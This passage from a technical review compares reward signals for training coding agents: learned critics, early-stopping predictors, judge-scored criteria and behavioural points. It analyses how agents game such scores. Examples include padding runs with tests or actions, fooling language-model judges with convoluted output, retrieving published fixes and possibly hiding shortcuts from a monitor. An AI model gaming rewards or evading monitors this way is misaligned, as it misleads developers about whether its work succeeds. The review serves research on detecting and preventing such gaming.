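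For the training experiment, Shum and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model that could already work as an agent. It made 16 runs on each task. The training method was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way but limits changes to the model for each run as a whole, not for each token. The main reward combined SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, with the test result:

- score + 1 if the tests passed
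- score − 0.5 if the agent did not finish
- score alone in all other cases.

With this reward, a failed run can never rank above a passing one, because a pass earns at least 1 and a failure at most 1. The critic's scores can still rank the passing runs among themselves and the failed runs among themselves. If four runs have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and only the first two pass, their advantages are +1.17, +0.77, −0.70 and −1.24. Test results alone would give +1, +1, −1 and −1. When every run in a group fails, the test results are identical, so the critic's scores alone determine the update unless some runs did not finish.

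After training, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. The difference is 15 tasks out of 500 with a single attempt at each, and Shum and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance could explain much of it. But the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
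|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On these benchmarks, SWE-RM alone was about as good a reward as the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but did worse later. Shum and colleagues attribute the later weakness to errors in the critic's scores.

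Success may have been easier for SWE-RM to predict here than it would be on tasks without tests. The agent trained on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and SWE-RM's training data came partly from the same two collections. If any tasks appeared in both training sets, SWE-RM had already been trained on labelled attempts at them.

The poorly calibrated critic in the last row selected runs about as well as better critics did, and so did the early critic whose training run collapsed. But the successful and unsuccessful critics also differed in their training data. SWE-RM and the better early critic were trained on runs by Qwen and Claude models on tasks from several collections. Both unsuccessful critics were trained only on Claude's runs on SWE-rebench tasks, then used to score a Qwen agent. The lack of Qwen runs in their training data could have caused the poor AUROC, the poor calibration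 and the failed reinforcement learning. In principle, calibration would be easy to test separately by distorting one critic's scores without changing their order, then training one agent on the original scores and another on the distorted ones.

### Predicted rewards for runs that stop early

Precog-RM, which compares a run with known successes and failures on the same task, has a more limited role in training. *Divergent Paths* uses it to stop runs once their outcome looks clear. Only the stopped runs receive the predicted outcome as their reward, while runs that finish receive their true reward. Stopping runs early can save a lot of computation, because generating runs took 89% of the total in ordinary GRPO training.

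The agent was Qwen3-8B, working on the shop tasks of Tau2-Bench. The researchers trained it on 74 tasks for 50 batches, each with 20 tasks and 16 runs per task. They trained it three times in each configuration, with a different random seed each time, and tested it on 40 other tasks. Before training, it succeeded on 20.8% of attempts.

In the "own" configurations, Precog-RM's labelled runs were ones that the agent had completed earlier in training, so savings began only after the agent had tried a task. In the "pre-collected" configurations it started with 16 runs per task by a larger Qwen model. Some configurations also forced the first 4 runs in each group of 16 to finish:

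| Labelled runs | Confidence threshold | Runs forced to finish | Computation saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | n/a | all | n/a | 35.0 ± 3.6% |
| Own | 0.80 | 4 of 16 | 10.1% | 35.6 ± 2.1% |
| Own | 0.70 | 4 of 16 | 25.3% | 32.2 ± 2.8% |
| Own | 0.70 | none | 35.5% | 32.8 ± 6.1% |
| Own | 0.65 | none | 43.0% | 30.8 ± 3.0% |
| Pre-collected | 0.80 | none | 47.3% | 31.9 ± 3.7% |
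| Pre-collected | 0.70 | none | 63.0% | 28.3 ± 3.4% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three seeds. *Divergent Paths* emphasises the 47.3% saving because the agent trained with it had a success rate of 31.9%, which is within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO's. That agent achieved 78% of the improvement from ordinary training, while the agent trained with the 63.0% saving achieved 53%.

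With only three seeds per method, a difference within one standard deviation is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. Based on the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference between 31.9% and 35.0% runs from a loss of 11.4 points to a gain of 5.2. Ordinary training improved performance by 14.2 points, so the data are compatible both with no loss and with losing most of that improvement. Even the 63.0% configuration, which the researchers regard as clearly worse, has an interval that includes zero (−14.6 to +1.2). The test was also small, with three attempts at each of 40 tasks, so chance could account for much of the spread between seeds.

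Five of the six configurations finished below ordinary GRPO, and success rates generally fell as the savings grew. Together, these results suggest that stopping more runs reduces success, though the experiment is too small to measure the effect precisely.

The forced runs guarantee that at least a quarter of the rewards in each group are true, and they supply new labelled runs as the agent changes. The only configuration that matched ordinary GRPO forced four runs to finish, but it also had a stricter threshold than most of the others, so either could explain the match. The two "own" configurations with a threshold of 0.70 differ only in the forced runs. Forcing four runs to finish reduced the saving by about 10 points and did not raise the average success rate. The spread between seeds was smaller with the forced runs, but with three seeds that could easily be chance.

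The researchers had chosen the configurations by replaying Precog-RM on completed runs from ordinary training. In this simulation, the saving with pre-collected runs was 47.5% when 84% of the predictions were correct. About one in six stopped runs would then receive the wrong reward. If the errors were equally common among successes and failures, a and b would both be 0.16, and the signal from the stopped runs would shrink by about a third.

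The average reward late in training was 0.29 to 0.37, compared with 0.30 for ordinary GRPO. *Divergent Paths* takes this as a sign that the predicted rewards introduced no bias. But if that average includes the predicted rewards, it is not an independent check on them.

The savings take into account a generous allowance for computing the embeddings, but not the computation used to make the pre-collected runs. The comparison gives every configuration the same number of batches, but a developer with a fixed budget would want to compare the 47.3% configuration with ordinary GRPO stopped after about half as much computation.

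### Rewarding the first forty steps

Precog-RM lets undecided runs continue, so some of its rewards will probably always be true ones. Yao and colleagues propose CER (Contextual Early Reward), which uses no true rewards while a coding agent trains. It stops every run after at most 40 steps and has a language model score the steps so far.

CER uses test results only before training. The researchers first collect completed runs on each training task and test them. GPT-5.6 Sol then compares the first part of successful and failed runs and writes criteria for that task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or recovered from a wrong idea. The researchers keep new criteria only if these criteria improve the ranking of successful runs over failed ones. Wang and colleagues instead used a fixed checklist of 24 behaviours for every task.

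During training, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, scores each unfinished run on these criteria. With a score rₖ on criterion k and a weight wₖ, the reward is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Searching over possible weights raised the share of correctly ordered success-failure pairs to 72.9%, from 66.4% with the weights that GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed. The pairs used for this check were new, but they came from the same runs as the pairs used in the search, so the 72.9% is probably too high.

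CER limits the effect of small random differences between scores in two ways. It subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so nearly equal scores produce only small updates. It also discards a group if the judge cannot distinguish between the runs or their scores are too similar.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on three different splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 tasks for training, 50 for choosing the best version of the agent and 200 for the final test. They compared CER with TMax, a training recipe that uses test results:

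| Training reward | Average tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 44.5 ± 0.8% |
| Test results (TMax) | 49.7 ± 1.1% |
| Test results, training on the first 40 steps only | 49.8 ± 0.8% |
| CER | 51.6 ± 0.9% |

CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens than TMax over the same number of training steps, including the tokens for judging. That figure excludes the completed runs and the work of writing the criteria, so the overall saving depends on how often a developer reuses them. The ± figures cover only the randomness of the final test. Each method had one training run per split, so a difference of 1.9 points could still be due to luck in training.

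CER did surprisingly well, given that its scores agreed only modestly with the test results. Among 21,938 pairs of runs with different test results, CER ordered 60.9% correctly, counting ties as errors. If the scores were only a noisy version of the test results, they would retain about a fifth of the signal.

Several differences could have made up for this. TMax discarded 34.3% of its groups because every run in the group earned the same reward, while CER discarded only 9.9%. This left CER with more comparisons to learn from, which is valuable with only 250 training tasks. The scores may also reward good early work in a run that later fails for another reason. The criteria come from a much stronger model that was given successful runs, so training may also have passed on some of that model's knowledge about how to solve the tasks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it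 does rule out that training on only the first 40 steps was enough by itself, since this did not help when the reward was the test result.

CER therefore saves computation on tasks that have tests, but it can't stand in for tests on tasks that lack them. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues tried rewards based on criteria written without the task's test results, but these rewards gave only weak guidance and did not match training on tests.

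That version did work for selection. The agent pauses every 20 steps, the judge scores eight continuations, and the agent extends the best ones. The judge draws on lessons from its past mistakes on other tasks, more than half of them from the same repository. With pauses up to step 60, this method solved 67.6% of tasks with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 71.4% with Qwen 3.6 27B. The best method that judged complete runs solved 63.4% and 69.4%. Some of this gain may come from the search itself, since branching from a promising point produces better candidates than making eight independent attempts does.

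### Points for good habits

A developer could also write the reward by hand. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, describes ProcGrep, a tool that searches logs for sequences of actions and can award points for them. An example reward looks like this:

| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two searches or file reads before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Any edit | +0.15 |
| A test within five steps of an edit | +0.25 |
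| Submitting | +0.10 |
| A test before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Five edits in a row | −0.15 |
| No search or file read before the first edit | −0.05 |

This reward needs no outcome labels and almost no computation. Oderinwale used it to score existing runs, not to train a model, and described the point values as relatively arbitrary.

The scores bear little relation to how well the agents performed:

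| Agent | Tasks solved | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 | 59.0% | 0.345 |
| SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 | 50.7% | 0.397 |
| DARS with DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0% | 0.468 |
| Agentless with Claude 3.5 | 40.7% | 0.600 |
| Moatless with DeepSeek-V3 | 30.7% | 0.187 |
| SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 | 23.9% | 0.447 |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4o | 19.8% | 0.383 |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 18.0% | 0.381 |
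| SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus | 11.7% | 0.384 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.12. Claude 4 solved the most tasks but earned fewer points than Claude 3 Opus, which solved the fewest. The tool detected no tests by Claude 4 within five steps of an edit, but Claude 4 may have run tests through general shell commands that the tool did not recognise as tests. The same parsing problem affects other behavioural features.

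GRPO requires ranking runs by the same agent, and a comparison between agents cannot show whether the points would help with that. They would not help for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure and earned 0.60 points on every run, although it solved only 41% of the tasks. Every run in a group would have an advantage of zero, so the agent could learn nothing from this reward.

For other agents, the reward would be useful only if the rewarded actions help them solve tasks. The largest reward is for running a test soon after an edit, whether or not the test passes. But GPT-5.2 did not solve more tasks when Chen and colleagues told it to write tests.

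SWE-RM, Precog-RM and CER all use the content of a run, so their results do not show how an agent would respond to a reward based only on counts of its actions. Masud and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers up to December 2025 and sorted the rewards for software tasks into five types: test and compilation results, code coverage, similarity to a reference, retrieval quality and learned preferences. None of these is a count of the agent's actions, although a few systems add a small term for the length or format of the output.

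For fixing issues, Masud and colleagues recommend using test results as the main reward wherever tests exist, with other signals as support. They describe Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing short programs that rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes. A developer could similarly use behavioural points only to rank runs that pass. The agent would then get no reward for good habits that end in a wrong patch, but the points would not help on tasks without tests.

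Robotics researchers have used learned success classifiers as rewards for years. To teach a robot arm to close a drawer, for example, they can train a classifier on camera images of open and closed drawers and use its output as the reward. That output depends mostly on the state the robot has produced, not on the movements that led to it, so the classifier works more like a coding task's tests than like a behavioural classifier. Success is also easier to detect, because one image often shows whether a drawer is closed, while a finished patch rarely shows as clearly whether it works.

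## How optimisation can game the score, and what limits it

A coding agent controls most of what a behavioural score measures. Running tests early and reading files before editing may be more common in successful runs, but an agent can do both and still submit a wrong patch. Researchers call it gaming, or reward hacking, when training raises a score while the true success rate stalls or falls. The agent need not intend to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earned a high score.

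### How cheaply an agent can fake each feature

Some features are much harder to fake than others. The table lists them from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement based on how the features work, not a measurement.

| Feature | How an agent could show it without solving the task |
|---|---|
| Few errors, few repeated commands, few edited files | do less, or vary the commands slightly |
| Statements that it has checked its work | write the sentence |
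| A high share of test runs, files read before the first edit | run or read almost anything |
| A passing test after the last edit | write a test that always passes, or rerun one that the bug never affected |
| A test that fails before the edit and passes after it | reproduce one symptom and patch only that |
| Hidden tests that pass | find the published fix, tamper with the grader, or exploit gaps in the tests |

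Most of the features that small classifiers use belong in the first three rows. Combining many of them gives only limited protection against gaming, because a run can be short, tidy and well tested but still produce the wrong result. Empty actions are less likely to raise the score when a critic reads the whole run, but the agent can still influence that score because it writes much of the text the critic reads.

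Counts of an agent's actions are ambiguous even before anyone trains on them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on behavioural rewards for coding agents, notes that few steps may mean efficiency or premature stopping, and that many searches may mean care or a lack of focus. It therefore also measures how actions connect, such as whether searches lead to edits and whether the agent then tests them. These measures are slightly harder to fake, but an agent can still satisfy them by searching for a file, editing it wrongly and running a test.

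A developer can also assign points to favour almost any style of work. Oderinwale scored existing runs with two opposite sets of points, one that rewards alternating edits with tests and another that penalises tests and rewards submitting straight after an edit. An agent could learn to score well under either set without producing a working patch.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) pays coding agents for progress instead of activity. It keeps a running total, Φ, of milestones such as relevant files opened and tests repaired, and the reward for step t is the change in that total:

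reward at step t = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

An agent earns nothing for opening the same file a second time. If it breaks a feature, lowering Φ from 0.4 to 0.3, and then repairs it, the rewards of −0.1 and +0.1 cancel. *SWE-MILE* concludes that such rewards naturally prevent reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the method clips large changes in test results asymmetrically, so losses and gains may not cancel exactly. The method also needs tests and a list of relevant files, so it adds detail to a test reward but doesn't replace one.

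### What makes a reward hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the true objective. It is hackable if switching from one policy (a way of choosing actions) to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable.

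The earlier example of two ways of working fits this definition. The one that succeeded less often earned more reward because its failures looked convincing. A classifier that never scores a failure above a success can still be hackable, because it may accept some failures and reject others.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions randomly, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every imperfect score is therefore hackable in this sense, so the definition doesn't help a developer decide which score is safer.

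*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a more practical definition of hackability, relative to a base policy such as the agent before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's driving example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. The two correlate in ordinary traffic, but the policy that maximises average speed serves drivers worse than typical human driving does. For a success classifier, a good AUROC on recorded runs shows only that the score correlates with success on those runs. It doesn't show what will happen when an agent maximises the score.

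### How hard selection and training push

Best-of-N selection can make any kind of run at most N times as likely. If one run in 10,000 fools the classifier completely, choosing the best of 16 returns such a run at most 16 times in 10,000. Training has no such limit, because rewarding a run that games the classifier makes similar runs more common, and those runs are then rewarded too.

The usual measure of how far optimisation has moved an agent is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the runs that the optimised agent produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each run has become. For best-of-N selection, let u be the share of possible runs that score below a given run. That run wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower, so selection makes it N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this number gives

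KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is an upper bound, because tied scores reduce the effect of selection. The bound is 0.19 for two runs, 1.20 for eight, 1.84 for sixteen and only 5.91 for a thousand.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which studied language models that answer prompts. A "gold" reward model stood in for the truth, so the researchers could measure the true reward at every stage while they optimised answers against a less accurate proxy. The gold reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

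change in gold reward = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, it peaks at a KL of about 7.4 and falls back to its starting value at a KL of about 55.

At the same KL, best-of-N selection was further along its curve than reinforcement learning, both while the gold reward was rising and while it was falling. Training therefore does no more harm per unit of KL, but it is riskier because it can continue long after selection has reached its limit. Selection still carries some risk, as the earlier example of a classifier with a few confident errors showed.

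*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also tested a correction for answer length, because longer answers can be preferred without being better. The correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Removing one known shortcut from a behavioural score might likewise leave enough others for the agent to exploit. All of these curves describe single answers, and nobody has shown that they fit long agent runs.

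### When reward doubles and success falls

In this invented example, a classifier accepts or rejects each run and never rejects a correct patch. Accepted runs receive a reward of 1.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 30% | 25% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 45% |
| Wrong and rejected | 65% | 30% |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The reward doubles while the success rate drops by five points. Before training, the classifier accepted 7% of failed runs. After training, the same classifier accepts 60% of them, because the agent has learned to produce the failures that it accepts. The earlier result that training can tolerate a fixed error rate therefore doesn't apply.

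Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this split between correct and wrong runs that a verifier accepts. (A verifier is any check that supplies the reward, and RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the share of runs that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The true success rate is then p(1 − q). It falls during training whenever

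p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The right side is the success gained because the verifier accepts more runs. The left side is the success lost because a larger share of the accepted runs are wrong. In the example, doubling acceptance would have raised success from 30% to 60% if still only 14% of accepted runs had been wrong. But that share rose to 64%, which lowered success by 35 points, from 60% to 25%.

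Moya and colleagues also derive when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly makes correct, wrongly accepted and rejected runs more likely. The wrong share of accepted runs grows if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when learning to do correct work instead of rejected work favours convincing failures even more than correct runs. This could happen if the agent learns to test more and the tests raise its score more than they improve its patches. The term can also be negative, in which case correct runs can gain more than convincing failures. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so every wrongly accepted run makes training favour such runs more.

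The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start can therefore determine whether optimisation improves correctness. In their simulations of simple one-step decisions, both reward and correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 30% wrong, correctness first improved and then declined. With 50% wrong, it declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This result doesn't estimate what would happen to a coding agent, because the researchers had deliberately taught the model some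 gaming before this training and the task made gaming easy.

A developer can't detect such a collapse from the verifier's feedback alone. Suppose that in one case every accepted run is correct, and in another some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same scores, runs and updates, and no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. Moya and colleagues prove this for any labelling of the accepted runs as correct or wrong. A rising average score is therefore not evidence that the agent is getting better. In practice, developers also have other information. They know, for instance, that a run without an edit cannot have fixed a bug, and they can catch some gaming by reading runs.

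### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

Studies of gaming usually have to infer the true reward from a separate test. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task on which a program can calculate the true reward exactly for every answer. A language model with 4 billion parameters explains why an authorisation rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features behind the decision. The rules use ten features, such as the user's role, which have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine a decision.

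The true reward is the F1 score of the cited features, which balances precision and recall, minus small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If the model cites eight features, including the only three that matter, recall is 1, precision is 0.375 and the F1 score is 0.55.

The researchers then made seven kinds of faulty verifier:

- The outcome-only verifier checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons.
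- The sufficiency verifier rewards citing enough features to fix the decision.
- The recall-only verifier rewards citing the necessary features and doesn't penalise extra ones.
- The noisy verifier misreads each feature as cited or not cited with a fixed probability.
- The coarse verifier cannot tell related features apart.
- The outdated verifier uses a set of rules with one rule missing.
- The seventh uses a language model, Claude Haiku, to identify the cited features.

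Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two answers, with ties counting half. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this would be 1 minus the AUROC. They then trained the model for 150 steps against each verifier while the exact one scored every answer. The model's true reward before this training was 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Where the table gives two values, they come from two training runs:

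| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True reward after training | Verifier's own score at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00 | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| Outdated | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
| Coarse | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.961, 0.975 |
| Language model | 0.09 | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.04 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
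| Noisy, 30% | 0.31 | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Outcome only | 0.50 | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Sufficiency | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |

The model gamed the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features, since extra features could only raise the score. With the sufficiency verifier, it ended up citing an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in the other, compared with about four with the exact verifier. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

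The noisy verifiers did as much harm at the higher error rates, but their scores were below the true reward, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. With the sufficiency verifier, the developer would have seen a nearly perfect score. The outcome-only verifier failed because the model almost always stated the right decision. All the answers in a group therefore earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

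Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it tends to score answers above their true reward, and pessimistic if it tends to score them below. For the same amount of selection error reaching the updates, optimistic verifiers reduced the true reward 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier rewards bad behaviour, which the model can then learn, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good work.

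Training with the sufficiency verifier instead of the exact verifier lowered true reward by 0.218 in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replications with other software, models and settings. The reduction was clearly distinguishable from chance in seven of the ten. For one model, it grew from 0.017 to 0.087 after more preliminary training, so a more capable model may be better at finding the verifier's flaw.

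Giving a run points for good habits is similar to using the recall-only verifier. The run gains points for including a test or a file read and loses none for extra tests and reads. The experiment used short explanations and small models, so it applies to agent runs only by analogy.

### Agents trained on judged behaviour

The closest direct evidence about a behavioural reward comes from video editing. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent inspects footage with tools over dozens of turns and then delivers its work. One language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each action, and a different one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped to score the finished work. The advantage for each turn was

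advantage = outcome advantage + λ × behaviour advantage

In one version, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it started at 0.5 and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30. The results on 81 new tasks were:

| Training | Outcome score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and behaviour, fixed λ | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
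| Outcome and behaviour, λ falling to zero | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the behaviour score kept rising while the outcome score fell after update 30. The agent looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. These are reasonable habits, but the agent then kept gathering evidence until it ran out of budget, often without delivering anything. The padding was similar to that in the authorisation experiment, except that here the agent padded its run with actions.

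Including the true outcome in the reward did not prevent the problem, because the behaviour term could still reward individual turns in an unfinished run. The behaviour score did help on the longest tasks, which involve sound and transitions. There, the fixed weight beat training on outcomes alone (0.239 against 0.201), and the falling weight did better than both (0.293). Zhao and colleagues chose the period for reducing λ after watching the fixed version go wrong, and a developer without outcome scores would not have known when to reduce it. The comparison uses the final model from each method, so luck in training may explain some of the differences.

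Agents can also learn to fool the judge that scores them. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence and uses a language model to compare free text, such as the wording of a message. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where only the final message counted, by filling that message with increasingly complex strings of code. In one example, the language model accepted a message that contained convoluted conditional statements and no answer.

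Froger and colleagues added a check on the message's style that was not specific to any task. They report that it stopped the exploit and prevented further gaming in later experiments, but give no rates. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model that judged the whole run by itself. Those runs came from various existing models, so the 99% may not hold for an agent trained to satisfy the verifier.

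The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar weakness in judges of web pages. Models trained with judges that read source code and screenshots wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. When the judge instead had the page operated in a browser, the code did not grow in this way and test results were better. Both this case and Gaia2's involve judges of what an agent delivered, but they are relevant to behavioural critics because those critics also read text that the agent can shape.

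### Make behaviour count only after success

The video experiment added the behaviour term to the outcome term. Where tests exist, giving behavioural points only to runs that pass them is safer, as in the earlier suggestion based on Posterior-GRPO. The agent can still pad a successful run with useless actions, which wastes computation, but a wrong patch gets no behavioural points. The combined reward in the SWE-RM experiment protects less well, because it can still favour one failed run over another.

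Masud and colleagues describe this kind of adaptive weighting as being at an early stage. They also advise developers to give rewards at the finest level for which they have reliable feedback. If nobody can tell whether a patch is correct until it is complete, rewards for single steps are hard to justify. Penalising untidy work, even in passing runs, could discourage good patches, because some of the Lucky Passes that Sahoo and colleagues found used a sound but unusual approach.

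### Update the score as the agent changes

Agents can also game the tests, and reading the runs can help detect this. The Qwen Team examined runs in which its agent used possible shortcuts. The agent retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of runs, and 72.3% of those passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all runs. If a classifier were trained on these test results, runs that passed by cheating would be labelled as successes.

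The team added a monitor that reads the commands, network access and edits in each run and penalises suspicious patterns during training. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects new runs, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcut to the list. The results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, were:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
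|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor. The results are direct evidence that a score based on a coding agent's behaviour can help as a penalty. But the monitor used in training also counted the shortcuts, so the 0.6% leaves out any shortcut that the agent learned to hide or that the reviewer never noticed. The results include no comparison between the updated monitor and a fixed one, so they don't show how much the updates contributed.

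Updating a critic in the same way would mean labelling some of the agent's newest runs and retraining the critic on them. Zainullina and colleagues expected their critic to need this after it overrated actions chosen during lookahead.

### Check some of the high scorers

An audit checks a run's true outcome, for example through human review or more thorough tests. When only a few audits are possible, auditing accepted runs is most efficient, because those are the runs whose reward may be wrong. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used audits to lower the probability of wrong answers that the verifier had accepted. They removed any part of this correction that would have changed how fast acceptance grew, so that the probability taken from wrong answers went to correct ones. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, compared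 with 2.2% without audits.

Simply replacing the score with the true outcome in a quarter of cases would be much weaker. Suppose an honest approach succeeds 30% of the time, while a gaming approach always fails and always fools the classifier. With random audits of a quarter of the runs, gaming still earns an average of 0.75 against 0.30. To make it unprofitable, the developer would have to audit more than 70% of the runs or subtract more than 1.8 points for each failure that an audit exposes:

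0.75 − 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.30

The forced completions in the Precog-RM experiment were like such audits but had no penalty, and they did not clearly raise success. The 95.2% also depends on the digit task, where one kind of wrong answer was common and an audit could identify it with certainty. Coding agents may have many rare ways of gaming the score, and the sample may miss a new one.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses a weaker check, measuring agreement with another model, Kimi-2.5, on sampled pairs of runs during training. This needs no tests, but both models may misjudge the same convincing failures.

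### Abstain, or limit how far the agent moves

A classifier can also abstain from supplying a reward when its prediction is uncertain. CER discards groups of runs with nearly equal scores, and Precog-RM lets undecided runs continue to their true outcome. Neither experiment measured whether this reduces gaming. Abstaining when uncertain probably wouldn't stop a successful exploit, because a run that games the classifier gets a confident score. Precog-RM can give a confident score even to a run unlike any in its data, so abstaining on such runs would be a more relevant safeguard, but this is untested.

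Many training methods penalise the agent for moving too far from its starting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a penalty on KL divergence from that policy raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so it offered little more than stopping earlier would have. Moya and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also losing correct ones. In one of their simulations, wrongly accepted answers still became more common under a method that penalises steep updates.

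Stopping early can work if the developer knows where true success peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must depend on how many labelled comparisons were used to train the proxy, so a limit that suits one classifier may be too loose for another trained on less data. The developer can find the peak by testing the agent at intervals on tasks that have real tests. These tasks need to resemble the ones without tests, or the agent may game the score on the untested tasks while its results on the tested ones still look sound.

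### Test the score before training on it

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a verifier's selection error on prepared examples before training, and noting whether the verifier tends to score too high or too low. Their examples include correct explanations, partial ones and ones padded with irrelevant features. A developer could test a behavioural classifier similarly by inserting tests and file reads that change nothing into failed runs and checking whether the scores rise. If they do, an agent could learn to pad its runs in the same way.

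This kind of audit correctly predicted the result for the language-model verifier. The researchers had expected gaming because the verifier's average score at the start of training was 0.884, while the true reward was 0.731. On the audit's prepared examples, however, the verifier scored the worse answer higher only 9% of the time and tended to score slightly too low. The trained model ended at 0.865, about level with the average of 0.871 for the exact verifier. This was a single training run, and an audit covers only the forms of gaming that somebody thought to include.
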